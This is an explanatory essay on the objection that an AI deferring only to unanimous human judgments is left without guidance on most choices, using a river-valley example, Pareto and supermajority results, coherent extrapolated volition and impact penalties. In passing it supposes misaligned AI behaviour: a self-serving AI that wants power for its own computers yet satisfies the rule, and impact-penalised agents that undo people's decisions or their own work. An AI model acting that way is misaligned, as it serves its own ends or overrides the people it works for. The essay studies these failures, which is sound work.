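# The incompleteness objection to deferring only to clear human value judgments

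## What it means to defer to clear human judgments

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. This requires deciding whose values count, and which of them, because people disagree about ethics and the engineers who train a system have no special authority to settle the matter. One proposal is a partial answer, a rule of deference under which the AI must prefer whatever humans clearly or unanimously prefer. The incompleteness objection is that this rule covers too little. People clearly agree on few comparisons, so an AI could follow the rule perfectly and still lack guidance on most of its choices.

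A clear judgment is a comparison of two options on which all the relevant humans agree, or enough of them to meet a stated threshold. The deference principle requires the AI to share every such judgment. A small invented example helps show how much this requires.

### Five plans for a valley

Suppose a region must choose one of five plans for a river valley, and the choice affects farmers, a town and fishers. A dam would store water for the farmers and supply the town with power, but harm the fishers. A costlier dam would be identical except for its higher price, which all three groups would help pay. Restoring the wetland would bring back the fish but flood some farmland. A mixed scheme would do a little of everything, and the last plan is to leave the valley as it is. Each group scores the plans from 0 to 10.

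| Plan | Farmers | Fishers | Town | Plan that all three groups prefer to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 1 | 9 | none |
| Costlier dam | 9 | 0 | 8 | dam |
| Wetland | 1 | 9 | 4 | none |
| Mixed scheme | 5 | 5 | 6 | none |
| Status quo | 2 | 4 | 3 | mixed scheme |

The deference principle uses only the order within each column, so a 5 from the farmers and a 5 from the fishers need not represent equal benefits. The five plans make ten pairs, and the groups agree on only two. They all prefer the dam to the costlier dam, and the mixed scheme to the status quo. Some of the disagreements are narrow. For instance, the fishers and the town prefer the wetland to the status quo, while the farmers prefer the status quo by one point. The farmers and the town rank the dam first, and the fishers rank the wetland first.

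### The pairwise form and the top-option form

The principle has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger, pairwise form, the AI must prefer X to Y if all humans do. Economists call this condition unanimity or the Pareto principle. In the weaker, top-option form, the AI must prefer X to every available alternative if all humans do.

The pairwise form implies the top-option form. If everyone prefers X to every alternative, an AI that obeys the pairwise form must rank X above each of them. The reverse does not hold, as the valley example shows. The five plans can be ranked without ties in 120 ways. The top-option form allows all of them, because no plan is everyone's favourite. The pairwise form allows only the 30 that rank the dam above the costlier dam and the mixed scheme above the status quo. An AI that preferred the costlier dam to the dam, which nobody in the valley does, would comply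 with the top-option form and violate the pairwise one.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, consider both forms for AI systems that take in the stated preferences of many stakeholders. They find it implausible that people will have preferences detailed enough to identify a single best output from the enormous range a system could produce. They therefore compare outputs in pairs and hold that if everyone prefers one output to another, the system should not select the second.

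The difference between the two forms also depends on holding the menu fixed. When only two options are available, "every alternative" is a single option and the two forms are the same, so a designer who demanded the top-option form on every possible menu would also be demanding the pairwise form. This matters for an AI with broad duties, which will meet menus that nobody foresaw. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, about one human who considers handing an AI every decision in some rich range. Under certain structural assumptions, she can expect to do at least as well by delegating in every case only if the AI's preference on every pair of acts matches the one she would hold after learning what the AI believes and wants. Their human has a preference on every pair, whereas the deference principle requires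 a match only on the pairs where humans clearly have a preference.

### Partial orderings and sets of utility functions

A ranking is transitive if X above Y and Y above Z together imply X above Z. It is complete if it ranks every pair of options, either by placing one above the other or by treating them as equal. A transitive ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is partial. The unanimity ordering, which contains only the comparisons on which everyone agrees, is usually partial because one dissenter is enough to leave a pair unranked. It is still transitive as long as each person's ranking is transitive, because if everyone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then everyone prefers X to Z.

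A gap is a pair that clear judgments do not rank either way or as equal. A completion is a ranking that keeps every clear judgment and fills every gap. The valley has eight gaps, and its completions without ties are the 30 orders that the pairwise form allows. It is therefore easy to fill gaps consistently, but hard to find a reason to fill them one way rather than another.

Utility functions give a compact way to describe all this. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. A single function always produces a complete ranking, because of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. A set of functions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ produces a ranking by the rule

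$$X \succ Y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_i(X) > u_i(Y) \text{ for every } i.$$

Each column of the valley table is one such function. Adding a function to the set can remove comparisons but never create one. Without the fishers' column, the farmers and the town agree on nine of the ten pairs and share a favourite, the dam. With it, only two of those nine remain. Which comparisons remain therefore depends heavily on who counts as a relevant human. It also depends on how many people are included. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that agreement on a comparison becomes increasingly unlikely with many raters.

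The functions need not belong to different people. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) uses several functions for one expert who cares about several things, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. The expert can judge one option better than, worse than, equal to or incomparable with another, and judges them incomparable when each does better on some objective. A set of functions can also express an observer's uncertainty about what one person wants. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes methods that start from every ranking compatible with the person's known choices and count one option as "necessarily" preferred to another only when all those rankings agree. The formula is the same in each case, but a gap in the ranking can reflect disagreement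 between people, conflict among one person's goals or an observer's lack of information.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) distinguishes two requirements for respecting unanimity when individuals have gaps in their own rankings. The first is that if everyone judges X at least as good as Y, society must do so too. The second is that if nobody judges X at least as good as Y, society must not do so either. The two have almost the same consequences for people with complete rankings. But if everybody declines to rank X and Y, the second requirement bars society from ranking them in either direction. The deference principle requires the AI to follow preferences that people share, but still allows it to form a preference between X and Y when nobody has one.

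Loosening the threshold for a clear judgment closes some gaps but creates other problems. If agreement between two of the three groups is enough, all ten pairs in the valley are settled, and the ranking is dam, costlier dam, mixed scheme, wetland, status quo. The costlier dam comes second even though the fishers give it 0. In other cases there is no ranking, because majority preferences can run in a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, handle such circles by dropping some of the majority comparisons while keeping every unanimous one. Even a very high threshold can allow circles. If 100 people rank 100 options, each starting one place further along the same circular list, then for each option, 99 of the 100 prefer it to the next, and 99 prefer the last to the first. Only a requirement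 of full unanimity rules out circles for any number of options.

### Telling a gap from a tie

In a tie, people judge two options exactly equal, so any improvement to one of them makes it the better option. A gap can remain after an improvement. The valley case includes the costlier dam to show this. No clear judgment ranks the costlier dam against the wetland. Raising its score by one point for every group turns it into the dam. If the costlier dam and the wetland had been tied, the dam would beat the wetland. It does not, because the fishers still score the wetland at 9 and the dam at 1, so the original pair was a gap rather than a tie.

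The test works in only one direction, because an improvement that breaks a deadlock does not prove that there was a tie. The wetland and the status quo also form a gap, yet two extra points from the farmers would put the wetland ahead in every column. Proving a tie would require showing that every improvement, however slight, breaks the deadlock.

Philosophers apply the same test to value itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. A slightly more attractive legal career still does not seem better than the musical one, so the original two were not equal. Ruth Chang, who named this the small-improvement argument, states generally that if A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A is not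 better than, worse than or equal to B.

Several philosophers resist the conclusion, arguing that one career may be better without our knowing it, or that the word "better" may be too vague to yield an answer. Chang herself thinks that such options can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. These disputes concern gaps within a single person's judgment. The gaps in the valley can be explained without a theory of value, since each group ranks all five plans without difficulty and the gaps appear only when the groups' rankings are combined.

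The people who supply training data seldom get the chance to say that they can't rank two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the usual procedure makes them choose one and does not allow "incomparable" as a response.

### Optimal and undominated options

Gaps also change what it means to choose well. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An optimal option is at least as good as every other. A maximal, or undominated, option has no better available alternative, which under the deference principle means that people don't clearly prefer any alternative to it. Every optimal option is undominated. The converse holds when the ranking is transitive and has no gaps, which may be why people often confuse the two.

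Sen gives the example of a man who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh with no loss of life, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Even after reasoning as far as he can, he may be unable to rank the two outcomes or to judge them equally bad. He can still judge that either would be less terrible than the destruction of all Iraq. If all three outcomes were available, he would have reason to reject the last, leaving two undominated options.

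In the valley, the dam, the wetland and the mixed scheme are undominated, but none of them is optimal. Being undominated is a weak requirement. As Bachmann and colleagues point out, an outcome that is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else can meet it. Whether an option is undominated also depends on which other options are available. Only the cheaper dam dominates the costlier one. If the cheaper dam proved impossible to build, the costlier one would become undominated, since no clear judgment ranks it below the wetland, the mixed scheme or the status quo.

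### Why one would want such a rule

The deference principle is attractive because it forbids what everyone rejects without asking designers to settle ethics. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the question of who has the right to make decisions about alignment, and on what basis. A designer who builds in only the comparisons that everyone accepts has little to justify. Everyone would agree that choosing the costlier dam over the cheaper one is a mistake, and the designer can exclude that choice without a view on the worth of fish or farmland. The rule also avoids merging everyone's preferences into one aggregate for the AI to maximise, a heavier commitment that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds in most current approaches.

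Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' wider criticism still applies. They argue that preferences rest on reasons and values, and that a preference can be consistent without being morally acceptable. A preference could still be unacceptable even if everyone asked shares it, and this is most concerning for those who were not asked, such as animals and future generations.

Agreement can also mean little when it rests on conflicting beliefs. Suppose farmers and fishers both want a sluice gate on the river, the farmers because they are sure it will stay shut and the fishers because they are sure it will stay open. At least one group is wrong. Economists have known since the late 1970s that such cases cause formal problems. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), when beliefs differ, respecting every unanimous preference under uncertainty can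 force the collective ranking to follow a single individual. The valley scores avoid this problem by treating the consequences of each plan as known.

Standard training methods can fail even the pairwise form, which looks like a minimum that any sensible method would meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They studied reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score an AI's responses and so steer its training. In their counterexample, as Hollender and Kraiczy present it, responses are points on a plane. One evaluator prefers points further up and to the right, the other prefers points further left, and with suitable weights the best-fitting linear reward simply increases to the right. If a near copy of one response is added, shifted slightly left and a little more than that upwards, both evaluators prefer the copy, but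 the reward model scores it lower. This happens because the larger disputes dominate the training loss, and the tiny difference between the two responses contributes almost nothing to it. Hollender and Kraiczy found that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree, can fail in the same way. They restored the guarantee for linear rewards under idealised conditions, in which the training comparisons are equally long and point evenly in all directions.

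## The objection: most choices are left undecided

In the valley, clear judgments settle two pairs of plans out of ten. The incompleteness objection holds that this is the normal situation. It can be set out in four steps:

1. An AI must act. Doing nothing is one of its options, so it cannot avoid choosing.
2. The deference principle constrains the AI's preference between two options only when people clearly prefer one of them.
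3. People clearly prefer one of the two in few of the pairs that an AI will meet.
4. Therefore AIs with very different preferences, some of them bad, all satisfy the principle.

Few people would dispute that an AI must act, or that the principle gives no guidance where people have no clear judgment. The claim that people clearly rank few pairs of options needs evidence. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the few comparisons people do share don't exclude every bad AI. If clear judgments ruled out every catastrophe, the AI's freedom in the remaining choices might do little harm.

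The two clear judgments rule out little in the valley. Of the 30 rankings that the principle allows there, 12 put the dam first, 12 the mixed scheme and 6 the wetland. An AI that copied the farmers' ranking would comply. So would an AI that cared only about electricity for its own computers and used price to separate plans that supply equal power. This second AI would care about no one in the valley, but it would share both judgments. It would prefer the dam to the costlier dam because the dam is cheaper, and the mixed scheme to the status quo because the scheme supplies some power.

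The objection has no single author. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, come close to the deference principle when they call an AI socially aligned if its choices fit the partial ordering on which society generally agrees. They accept that this ordering contains no instructions where society disagrees. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that letting an AI treat some options as incomparable only postpones the problem until the AI has to act. The AI must then weigh the options implicitly, which brings back the common scale the designer wanted to avoid, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, which becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows.

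### Silence, division and ignorance

Clear judgments can be missing because of silence (nobody has considered the matter), division (people want different things), or ignorance (people lack a fact their judgment depends on). All eight gaps in the valley come from division, since the groups know what each plan would do and still disagree. If an engineer thought of a sixth plan, a row of small turbines that needs no reservoir, every pair that includes the turbines would be a gap caused by silence until the groups heard about the plan. Ignorance would be the cause if nobody knew whether fish would return to a restored wetland. The fishers might then decline to rank the wetland against the mixed scheme, though they would have a firm preference once they knew.

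People's preferences about AI are clearer on some questions than on others. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 open-ended responses in which people from 75 countries instructed an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. The rest did not mention it, but none of them asked for the opposite. People were more divided about human-like behaviour. Of the 229 who raised it, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings.

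Respondents also agreed less about truthfulness than they first appeared to. Some wanted claims backed by reputable sources, some wanted every side of a question, and a few wanted unpopular views that experts might reject. People who all ask for the truth could therefore disagree about which of two answers is better.

If a choice is undecided because people haven't stated a view, asking them can settle it, and if they lack information, evidence can help settle it. Neither remedy necessarily works when people disagree, and asking can cause disagreement, since the groups may quarrel over the turbines as soon as they hear of them. The AI must also be able to tell these causes apart to choose the right remedy.

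### How quickly unanimity disappears

A simple model gives a sense of how rare unanimity could be. Suppose that $n$ people rank the options independently and at random. On any pair, each person prefers X with probability one half. All of them prefer X with probability $(1/2)^n$, and all of them prefer Y with the same probability, so

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

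For three people, this chance of agreeing on a pair is 25%, which would give an average of 2.5 agreed pairs out of ten, compared with two in the valley. The chance falls to about 0.2% for ten people and to less than one in eight billion for 34.

When people agree on how to rank only a few pairs of options, their agreement also rules out few options. If ten people rank 100 options at random, the chance that all ten prefer a particular rival to a given option, so that the rival dominates it, is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 99 rivals dominates it is below 10%. On average, more than 90 of the 100 options are undominated.

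People do not rank things at random, but a large group is unlikely to be unanimous even when its members nearly agree. Suppose that each of 1,000 people independently prefers X to Y with probability 0.99. On average, ten will dissent, and the chance that none will is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's probability of dissenting would have to fall to about 0.07%, or to about one in 11.5 billion for a group of eight billion people.

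Correlated preferences can change this picture a great deal. Suppose that on a share $s$ of all pairs everyone has the same decisive reason, such as not wanting to drink poisoned water, and that people choose at random on the rest. The probability of unanimity is then

$$s + (1-s)\,2^{1-n}.$$

As the population grows, the second term vanishes but $s$ remains. A large unanimity ordering could therefore survive among billions of people, provided the shared reasons have no exceptions. If a reason moves each person independently with probability 99%, unanimity again becomes very unlikely in a large group.

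### How far people agree about AI behaviour

Studies of small panels find that people agree much more often than chance would produce, but still disagree on many items. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators independently gave each sample one of four labels. All three chose the same label 39% of the time, against about 6% for random guessing. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons of AI responses, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Both pairs agreed internally on only 27.6% of the comparisons. The crowdworkers and experts disagreed with each other on 9.2% of those, so all four people agreed on at most about a quarter of the total.

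Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected ten people's choices on each of 2,262 advice dilemmas with two possible actions. If the participants had flipped coins, they would have been unanimous on about four dilemmas, but there were enough unanimous cases for the researchers to analyse them separately. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule, and all ten participants preferred to wait. In another, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to a panicked team. Nine of the ten preferred to hide the fear, so a rule requiring strict unanimity would leave this choice undecided.

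Agreement among ten people is weak evidence of a clear judgment in a population. If 90% of a population holds a view, ten people drawn at random will all hold it about 35% of the time. Larger samples reduce that error, but Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, point out that some biases persist at any sample size. For instance, people who refuse to answer often differ systematically from those who respond.

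In a larger survey, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to sensitive prompts. They agreed about 80% of the time with a model that applied the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. That figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of a written standard, not agreement among the participants. If ten people each matched the model independently at that rate, all ten would match it only about 11% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone.

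*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also collected criteria for a good response to 986 prompts, which the same participants wrote and rated. The criteria often conflict, and in many cases no single response could reasonably satisfy them all. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context. The researchers could still extract four compatible, highly rated criteria for about 95% of the prompts, though they caution that these often reflect the dominant views in their sample. Scores built from the criteria matched the crowd's averaged ranking on about three quarters of pairs but matched an individual's choice on only a little over 60%, so an average can hide much of the disagreement among individuals.

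These studies probably understate how much people agree across everything an AI could do, because OpenAI chose prompts on which the ideal behaviour might be subjective, and Taubenfeld and colleagues kept only genuine dilemmas. Almost everyone would prefer a polite answer to a string of random letters, but researchers have no reason to ask about that. But this selection matters less than it may seem, because a competent AI discards absurd options early, and the choices that remain are likely to resemble the ones in these studies.

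### One spoiler is enough

A single person can remove all agreement, because if their ranking is the exact reverse of just one other person's, the two disagree on every pair and the unanimity ordering is empty. The person doesn't need to be a spoiler, someone whose preferences oppose those of everyone else.

Suppose a new resident of the valley reverses the farmers' ranking, putting the wetland first, then the status quo, the mixed scheme, the costlier dam and the dam. This removes both comparisons that everyone shared, so the principle now allows all 120 rankings, and every plan is undominated, including the costlier dam. Because the ordering is empty, the AI does not have to obey the newcomer, but the principle also does not stop it from paying more for an identical dam. The newcomer might hold this ranking without malice, sincerely believing that people should restore rivers and that anyone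 who insists on damming one should pay heavily for it.

Careless answers also destroy agreement, but more slowly. Each person who answers at random breaks about half of the remaining agreements, so ten such people would leave about one in a thousand intact.

A designer might respond by letting only the affected people judge each pair. Canidio (2026), in *Ordering by Unanimity*, proposes such a rule for blockchains, which are shared ledgers on which many applications run. When the applications involved in two transactions agree on their order, the ledger uses that order, and otherwise it uses a default. But when different applications judge different pairs, their unanimous judgments can form a circle. Suppose one application judges only A and B and puts A first, another judges only B and C and puts B first, and a third judges only C and A and puts C first. Then A comes before B, B before C,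 and C before A, even though no applications disagree. Canidio adds a procedure for breaking such circles and shows that attackers can create them by inserting transactions. The same circles could arise in the valley if different groups judged different pairs of plans.

### Supermajorities

The more obvious repair is to lower the threshold. Korinek and Balwit suggest that near-universal agreement could be enough. For example, they say society generally favours saving lives and opposes active discrimination against minorities, even if a small fraction of people disagree. With a threshold of this kind, a single dissenter can't block a judgment. It also works for 1,000 people who each agree with probability 0.99, since more than 99% of the time, at least 98% of them will agree.

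The difficulty is that supermajority preferences can also run in circles. Work by the political scientist John Ferejohn and the economist David Grether in the 1970s, and later by another economist, Joseph Greenberg, established how high the threshold must be to prevent this. With $m$ options, it is safe for every possible set of rankings only if a clear judgment requires the support of more than

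$$\frac{m-1}{m}$$

of the people.

To see why, suppose there were a circle of $m$ comparisons, each supported by more than $(m-1)/m$ of the people. Fewer than $1/m$ of the people would reject any one comparison, so fewer than $m \times 1/m$, or 100%, would reject at least one. Somebody would therefore have to accept the whole circle, which no one with a transitive ranking can do. A shorter circle is impossible for the same reason. With support of exactly $(m-1)/m$, a circle can occur, as in the earlier example of 100 people whose rankings start at different places in the same circular list.

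The required support is therefore more than two thirds for three options, more than 80% for five and more than 99% for 100. With three groups and five valley plans, all three groups must agree. The two-out-of-three rule produced a ranking of the plans only because the groups' scores happened not to form a circle. Once there are at least as many options as people, only unanimity guarantees that there is no circle. This applies even to an AI drafting a short email, because there are more possible drafts than people on Earth.

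This is a worst-case result, and designers may reasonably accept the risk. If everyone judges plans along the same line, such as from less to more water storage, and likes plans less the further they are from their own ideal, even simple majority preferences avoid circles. A designer could also drop the weakest comparison in any circle that appears.

A threshold has another drawback, which arises even without circular preferences. Suppose that fishers make up 4% of the valley's residents, that members of each group vote alike, and that the threshold is 95%. The fishers' views no longer affect any comparison. The farmers and the town together settle nine of the ten pairs, and the AI must now prefer the dam to the wetland, whereas strict unanimity would only have permitted it to choose the dam. The lower threshold leaves fewer choices undecided, but it does so by requiring the AI to side against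 the fishers, whom the dam would hurt most.

### The same complaint in welfare economics

Welfare economists faced this problem long before AI alignment researchers did. Under the Pareto criterion, one state of society is better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. A state is Pareto optimal if no available state is better in this sense. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen objected that requiring Pareto optimality excludes very little. An economy in which some people starve while others live in luxury can be Pareto optimal, as long as the poor cannot be helped without making the rich worse off.

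Sen also studied the Pareto-extension rule, which, as Canidio explains, treats two options as equally good whenever the Pareto criterion does not rank them. Every pair then has a ranking, and in any finite set some option is at least as good as every other.

The rule turns gaps into ties, which breaks transitivity. In the valley, it makes the dam equal to the wetland and the wetland equal to the costlier dam. If equality were transitive, the two dams would be equal, yet everyone prefers the cheaper one. Only the strict preferences remain transitive, which economists call quasi-transitivity. The rule also does not help much with the choice, because the plans it treats as joint best (the dam, the wetland and the mixed scheme) were already the three undominated ones. Anyone who prefers X to Y can still prevent Y from ranking above X, so with the spoiler present all five plans would tie.

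A cleverer rule could do better only by giving something up. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can meet all four of these conditions for every possible set of individual rankings: produce a complete and transitive ranking, respect unanimity, rank each pair using only people's rankings of that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. The gaps can still be filled, because every transitive partial ordering has at least one completion, as Edward Szpilrajn showed in a theorem published in 1930.

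### The reply that the principle is only a minimum

Defenders can accept this arithmetic and reply that the deference principle is a necessary condition for a good AI and was never a complete guide to action. Korinek and Balwit expect people to agree on many, though not all, of the most important choices. Counting pairs gives a choice between two shades of paint the same weight as a choice between peace and nuclear war. Korinek and Balwit also point out that societies deliberately leave some matters open, such as how a company designs its products. Human rights similarly secure a few widely accepted protections and leave people free to disagree about much else.

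Current systems can also fail to meet this minimum. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that some frontier models choose against the human consensus in 15 to 20% of cases where at least eight out of ten people agree. Grok 4, for instance, told the user to book the trip to Iceland.

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters in place of a large number of people. Three voters agree much more often than three thousand, so the unanimity ordering should be larger and the condition would cover more choices. But people would then have to agree on the principles. *The Specification Trap* adds that when principles conflict, the system must still decide which takes priority and cannot derive this from the principles themselves.

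The reply is right that incompleteness does not refute the principle, since a rule that forbids only some mistakes can still be worth having. But the principle still fails as a test of whether an AI is good, because the AI that wants electricity for its own computers passes it in the valley case. It is also not obvious that the important choices are the ones on which people agree. The choice between ruining a fishery and flooding farmland matters a great deal to the people involved, and they are divided over it. A very capable AI's most consequential choices may also be ones that nobody has considered, so there would be no clear judgments to follow.

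Existing models already give advice on such undecided choices, and they tend to give the same advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that when people split evenly between two actions, models recommended the same action in more than 91% of their repeated answers on average. Models from different families also largely agreed with one another. The deference principle doesn't affect which action they recommend, although their advice may push millions of users in the same direction.

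## Leaving undecided matters alone

The most cautious answer to the incompleteness objection is for an AI to act only where people clearly agree and leave everything else as it is. If it finds people evenly split, for example, it could decline to push them either way.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the best-known proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so Fred's extrapolated volition is to have box B.

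Some disagreements between people would remain after extrapolation, and Yudkowsky does not want the AI to settle them. In a statement reproduced on the online forum LessWrong, he says that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of what people would want. Where their wishes could develop in several directions, it should "hold satisficing avenues open", meaning keep acceptable possibilities available.

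Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates this with pizza. Suppose that, after extrapolation, nearly everyone wants not to be killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but people still want many different pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the deaths and leave the toppings alone. Toppings would account for most of the undecided matters, but leaving them undecided would do no harm, because people can choose their own pizza.

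Coherence is a looser standard than a clear judgment. It depends on both how many people hold a wish and how strongly they hold it, so a firm preference among 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one among 60%.

### Blocking and steering

Yudkowsky also proposed that preventing an outcome should require less agreement than bringing one about. The AI would need less agreement to avoid a narrow range of futures than a wide one, but more agreement to steer towards a narrow range than a wide one. If there were 1,000 possible futures, ruling out one would leave 999 open, whereas steering into one would rule out the other 999.

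He gives the example of predicting with 80% confidence that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The same asymmetry can help a minority protect something it cares about. Arbital argues that few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

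If people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

The case for such restraint is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. People can still build a dam next year if the AI leaves the valley alone, but if it builds the dam and the fish die out, nobody can bring them back. Restraint also keeps the main attraction of the deference principle, which is that designers don't have to settle disputed questions for everyone else.

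### Two rules for the valley

Two explicit rules capture much of this approach:

- **Rule (a):** act only if nobody is left worse off than at the baseline, the state of affairs against which the AI counts gains and losses.
- **Rule (b):** among the acts that rule (a) permits, prefer those that keep later choices open.

If $B$ is the baseline and $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility function, rule (a) permits an option $X$ only if

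$$u_i(X) \geq u_i(B) \text{ for every } i.$$

With the status quo as the baseline, the farmers start at 2, the fishers at 4 and the town at 3. Either dam would leave the fishers worse off, and the wetland would lower the farmers' score by a point. Only the mixed scheme and the status quo pass. Since all three groups prefer the mixed scheme to the status quo, the deference principle settles the choice between them. Rule (a) thus reduces the three undominated plans to one without comparing any group's gains with another's losses.

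The order in which the AI applies the rules matters. An untouched valley could still be used for a dam, a wetland or a mixed scheme, so the status quo probably keeps the most choices open. If rule (b) took priority over the deference principle, the AI would leave the valley as it is, even though everyone prefers the mixed scheme.

Under rule (a), one person can also block every change. The new resident who reverses the farmers' ranking prefers the status quo to the mixed scheme, so once that person counts, only the status quo passes.

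### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose the AI arrives after construction has begun, and the status quo is a half-built dam that the farmers score at 8, the fishers at 2 and the town at 8. Finishing the dam would lower the fishers' score by a point. The mixed scheme, the wetland, and removing the half-built dam to restore the old valley would each lower the farmers' and the town's scores by several points. Rule (a) therefore forbids every change.

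The baseline could also be lower than it looks. Suppose instead that nothing has been built, but an old flood bank will soon collapse beyond repair. If nobody acts, the groups' scores will fall to 0, 2 and 1. Both the wetland and the mixed scheme pass when measured against that future.

| Baseline | Farmers | Fishers | Town | Plans that leave nobody worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley as it is | 2 | 4 | 3 | mixed scheme |
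| Half-built dam | 8 | 2 | 8 | none |
| Valley after the flood bank collapses | 0 | 2 | 1 | wetland, mixed scheme |

The plans and their scores are the same in each row, and only the starting point differs. This gives people a reason to manipulate the starting point. The farmers would get 5 from the mixed scheme but 8 from a half-built dam, so they would gain by starting construction before anyone switches the AI on.

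AI researchers have met similar difficulties with impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward when it changes its environment too much. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the general form, which in simplified notation is

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $b_t$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

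*Low impact agency* (2023) reviews two natural baselines and finds a problem with each. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, the AI has an incentive to reverse changes that other people make. In the valley, it would have to stop the farmers from building a dam without its help, because the dam would push the fishers below their starting point. If the baseline is the world in which the AI never acted, the AI may have an incentive to undo its own work. For example, an AI might earn a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back, because the vase would have fallen and broken if the AI had done nothing.

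Rule (a) avoids the second problem, since it counts only losses and nobody loses from an unbroken vase, but it does not avoid the first. A designer who wants an AI to respect people's own decisions therefore has a reason to use inaction as the baseline, but this works only if inaction is safe.

### Whether inaction is neutral

In some models, inaction is the natural response to an undecided matter. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a robot takes no action when its options are incomparable. This is sensible for a cleaning robot, but as Lindner and colleagues point out, a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash.

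The same problem arises in the valley when the flood bank is failing. If the baseline is the valley as it is today, doing nothing breaks rule (a), because it leaves all three groups worse off. If the mixed scheme also proved impossible, the AI would have no permitted option, since building either dam would harm the fishers, restoring the wetland would harm the farmers, and waiting would harm everyone. If the baseline were instead the valley after the collapse, restoring the wetland would be permitted, but only because the farmers' fall from 2 to 1 would no longer count as a loss.

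A defender could say that an AI that lets the flood bank collapse has merely allowed harm, whereas one that floods the farmers' land has caused it. Many people accept some such distinction, but staying still does not always count as merely allowing harm. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) discuss a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which an earthquake throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay still, you seem to do more than allow the death. An AI that already controls a reservoir is in a similar position, because keeping the gates shut affects people downstream as much as opening them does.

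The pizza example makes inaction look more neutral than it often is, because each person gets a different pizza when the AI leaves toppings alone. The valley's residents share one valley, so if the AI leaves it alone, they all get the status quo, which none of the three groups ranks first.

Rule (a) also protects whoever benefits from existing arrangements. In a society with slavery, it would forbid an AI from freeing anyone, because slaveholders would lose. Yudkowsky intended extrapolation to help with such cases, and he mentions slavery as an institution that once seemed normal. If slaveholders would reject slavery after learning and reflecting more, the AI could count abolition as something they would want. Protecting the enslaved would then depend on the AI correctly predicting how slaveholders would change.

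### When permitted acts run out

The valley has only three groups, but in a large population, almost any major act will leave someone worse off. An act with a one-in-a-million risk of harming each person would harm about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people on average.

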